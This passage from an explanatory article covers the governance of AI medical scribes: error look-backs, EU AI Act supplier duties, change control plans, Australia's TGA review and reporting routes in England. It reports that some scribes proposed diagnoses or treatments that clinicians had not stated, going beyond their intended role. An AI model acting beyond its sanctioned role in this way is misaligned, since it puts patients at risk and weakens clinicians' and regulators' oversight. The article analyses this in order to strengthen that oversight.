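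For each patient, a clinician who wasn't involved decides whether the suggestion was right, whether anyone acted on it and whether the patient needs anything now. The answers also help with the later decision about approval. If the reviewers judge 40 of the 330 suggestions wrong, the hospital can give the oversight group an error rate of 12%, which is more useful than the opinions of doctors who liked the feature.

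Correcting the hospital's own record isn't enough, because copies of the note may have been sent elsewhere. In the Medical Republic's *How did AI scribes slip through the TGA loophole?*, Rebecca Bateson, an adviser at Australia's medical device regulator, imagines a scribe that wrongly records a child's inherited condition on both sides of the family. If the note reaches the national health record, it could count against the child years later when doctors are rationing ventilators. A look-back has to list everywhere each note went, such as the GP, another hospital or a funding panel, and send a correction to each.

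### How a new use changes legal duties

Under Article 25 of the EU's AI Act, a care organisation can legally become a supplier of an AI system if it changes the system's intended purpose and this makes a system that wasn't high-risk become high-risk. Suppose a public home-care service in Dublin instructs its scribe to score each person's eligibility for home support. That is a high-risk use under the Act, so the service could take on the supplier's duties. It would have to manage the system's risks, write the technical documentation and have the system formally assessed against the Act.

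The original supplier must normally help by providing information and technical access. It doesn't have to hand over the documentation if it has clearly stated that customers may not turn the product into a high-risk system. One line in the terms of use could therefore leave the Dublin service to meet all of the duties without the documentation. Like the Act's other high-risk duties, these won't start before December 2027.

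The article is easiest to apply when someone deliberately changes an instruction or a setting. If a funding panel merely falls into the habit of ranking people from the scribe's summaries, it's debatable whether anyone has changed the system's purpose, because the Act defines the intended purpose by what the supplier says it is.

Medical device law has similar rules. In the EU, an organisation that changes the intended purpose of a device already on the market can take on the manufacturer's obligations. In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs another FDA review before selling a previously reviewed device for a major new use. In Britain, as the MHRA's scribe examples show, a new function can make a product a medical device or move it into a higher class that needs outside certification.

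#### Changes agreed in advance

Manufacturers often update AI devices, and assessing every update anew would be slow. A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer agree some changes with the regulator beforehand. The plan describes each change, the tests it must pass and the risks it could bring. Congress added such plans to US device law in 2022, and the British, American and Canadian regulators have published joint principles for them. The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for changes the supplier specified at the first assessment.

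Suppose a plan for a falls score allows the manufacturer to retrain the score every six months on new hospital data, as long as it still catches at least 85% of falls in a fixed test set. The manufacturer can then release the retrained version without a new assessment. The plan would not allow the score to start predicting pressure sores, because the joint principles limit planned changes to the device's existing intended purpose.

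A hospital shouldn't treat the plan as its own approval, because the plan binds the manufacturer and doesn't cover a ward that starts using the score to allocate staff. A planned change can also breach the hospital's role statement, for example if the hospital approved one version and a retrained one replaces it overnight. McLaughlin and colleagues say organisations should understand how their suppliers manage updates, and asking for a copy of the plan is a good way to do that. A scribe that only summarises is not a device, so its supplier has no such plan.

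### Australia's review of AI scribes

Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, has had to respond to AI scribes that go beyond their role. Its review of these products grew out of its July 2025 report, *Clarifying and strengthening the regulation of Medical Device Software including Artificial Intelligence*. Users had told the regulator that scribes frequently proposed diagnoses or treatments the clinician had not stated. The TGA concluded that such scribes were medical devices and that suppliers may have been selling them illegally, according to the Medical Republic's *AI scribes come under TGA scrutiny*. The TGA also criticised developers who told care organisations to check the outputs themselves while limiting what they could learn about the training data and the model.

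The Medical Republic's *Vendors want AI scribe clarity, welcome TGA review* reported that suppliers mostly welcomed the review but asked the TGA not to stifle innovation. The chief executive of Heidi, a large scribe company, told Information Age that its product had no features that made it a device, and that the company would engage with the regulator if it introduced any. That promise is reasonable, but it relies on the company to notice when it has added such a feature.

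The TGA spent the next year talking to suppliers. It sent them a voluntary questionnaire, *Digital Scribes*, in which it warned that they might have to stop providing their products or remove features. Even a supplier whose product the TGA cleared would have to reassess it for every new feature. At a conference in Sydney in early August 2026, Tracey Duffy of the TGA announced that the review had "moved into compliance action". She said the regulator's concerns included scope creep, AI that influences clinicians' decisions, a lack of transparency, and missing controls for monitoring products in use. According to the Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns* (2026), she expected that some action could follow within 12 months.

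Information Age's *AI medical scribes could face Australian regulatory hurdle* (2026) reports that the TGA identified about 100 suppliers, received 40 replies and then examined the 12 most widely used products. The results came out in October.

| The TGA's view of the 12 products | Number |
|---|---|
| Included functions likely to make them medical devices | 8 |
| Needed more information | 2 |
| Unlikely to be medical devices | 2 |

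Two-thirds is a striking share, given that many of these products started as transcription tools. But the 12 products were the market leaders, and smaller products may have fewer features or less careful makers. *Should AI scribes used in clinical practice be regulated?* reports that no scribe was on Australia's register of approved devices when Medical Forum asked the TGA during the review.

Under the TGA's new guidance, a supplier whose update has turned a scribe into a medical device has three choices: stop supplying it until it is on the register, remove the function, or qualify for an exemption. The exemption covers software that only makes recommendations to a health professional. The software must show how it generated each recommendation, and it can't analyse information from another medical device. The guidance also takes into account how a reasonable user would use the product,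 given its design and marketing. This could make it harder for an Australian supplier to deny responsibility for a use that the product's interface encourages.

#### What the evidence could show

News coverage up to early December 2026 doesn't appear to include any enforcement against a named scribe supplier, though the TGA may have acted quietly. In *Software and AI compliance and reforms*, a set of TGA slides, Harradine lists the regulator's powers, which range from education and warning letters to injunctions, civil penalties and criminal prosecution. According to the slides, the TGA will start with voluntary compliance and escalate if necessary.

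The TGA told Medical Forum that its review drew on public information, developers' materials, user complaints and expert views, but didn't mention logs. It also asks anyone who reports a suspect product to attach screenshots. The regulator was asking whether products offer diagnoses, which a sales page or screenshot can prove. But this evidence doesn't show how often a product did so or in whose notes, so a hospital can't use the review to find which of its patients were affected.

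A hospital also shouldn't wait for a regulator to finish. The regulator's decision to spend a year talking to suppliers was defensible, since many may not have realised that the rules applied to them. But at 30 suggestions a week, a hospital that carried on as before would have added 1,560 drafts to its look-back over that year.

### Where to report it

The supplier should hear about every case, after it has been asked to preserve its records. The other reporting routes in England depend on what went wrong.

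| Route | What it takes | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| MHRA's Yellow Card scheme | Medical devices that harmed someone or could have | Tools that are not devices |
| NHS England's service for recording patient safety events | Events that harmed an NHS patient or could have | Assessments by council social workers |
| CQC | Deaths, serious injuries and suspected abuse in the services it regulates | A tool that hasn't yet hurt anyone |
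| ICO | Breaches of personal data, usually within 72 hours | Bad advice based on properly handled data |

A hospital whose AI scribe has started suggesting diagnoses should report this through the Yellow Card scheme, even if the product is labelled as administrative. If a patient has come to serious harm, the hospital also has a legal duty to tell them.

Most of these routes can be used only after harm or a near miss, whereas a well-run log review should detect a tool exceeding its role before either happens. The Australian form for reporting suspected breaches is better here because a clinician can report what a product does without showing that it injured anyone, but the form covers only products that may be devices. According to a government briefing note quoted by newsGP, many AI products, including scribes, fall outside the device framework and have little oversight.

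No row of the table covers the council's scribe and its list of next steps, because nobody has been injured, no data has leaked, and the product probably isn't a medical device. The council can still tell the supplier, its own oversight group and other councils that use the same scribe. Telling the other councils may do the most good, because they probably all received the June update.

*No more Robodebt* (Wright, 2026) describes an Australian private member's bill that would require transparency, human oversight and a right of review for automated decisions in aged care and disability services. A right of review would at least give someone outside the department a reason to look at an individual case, but private members' bills seldom become law.

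### Whether some unapproved uses should be allowed

Doctors may prescribe a medicine for a use outside its licence, and often do for children, because manufacturers have tested many medicines only on adults. Some unapproved uses of AI probably help people too. A social worker might ask the scribe to rewrite a care plan in short sentences for a man with a learning disability, a use nobody thought to include in the role statement. If the council punishes her, she may do the same next time on her own phone, where no log will record it.

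Mitchell (2026), in *Australian clinicians use AI to cut paperwork load*, reports a survey in which 85% of 772 Australian clinicians said they used AI without formal guidance. Heidi, which sells an AI scribe, ran the survey. Using AI without guidance is also different from breaking a rule. Even so, an organisation that starts by disciplining staff is unlikely to hear about most of what they do with AI.

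The comparison with off-label prescribing supports recorded exceptions to a tool's role much better than it supports letting the role drift. When a doctor prescribes off-label, a named person decides for one patient and records the drug and the dose, and the drug is the same next month. When an AI scribe gains a feature, it can affect a thousand notes a week without anyone having decided that it should, and the next update may change it again. One respondent to the survey by Smith and Ives, who has a chronic illness, wanted a paper trail of the reasoning behind each decision, with the same transparency if AI was involved. Such a trail usually exists for off-label prescribing but not for role expansion.

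A council can therefore allow exceptions if it makes them easy to record. The social worker fills in half a page with the new use, the clients it is for, the person responsible and an end date. A manager answers within five working days, because she will stop asking if answers take three months. The council logs each use and reads the first 40 outputs. It also promises not to discipline anyone who reports their own unapproved use, unless they concealed harm or ignored an explicit ban. Some uses shouldn't get the quick route, including any that suggest medication, affect a child's safety or decide how much care someone receives.

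Suppliers make a similar case about the cost of approval, and the TGA has conceded that regulation takes disproportionate time and money compared with developing software. But Duffy said that easing approval would depend on stronger monitoring after a product goes on sale, and that the mechanisms for this aren't in place. Suppliers who want lighter approval would have a better case if they gave customers usable logs.
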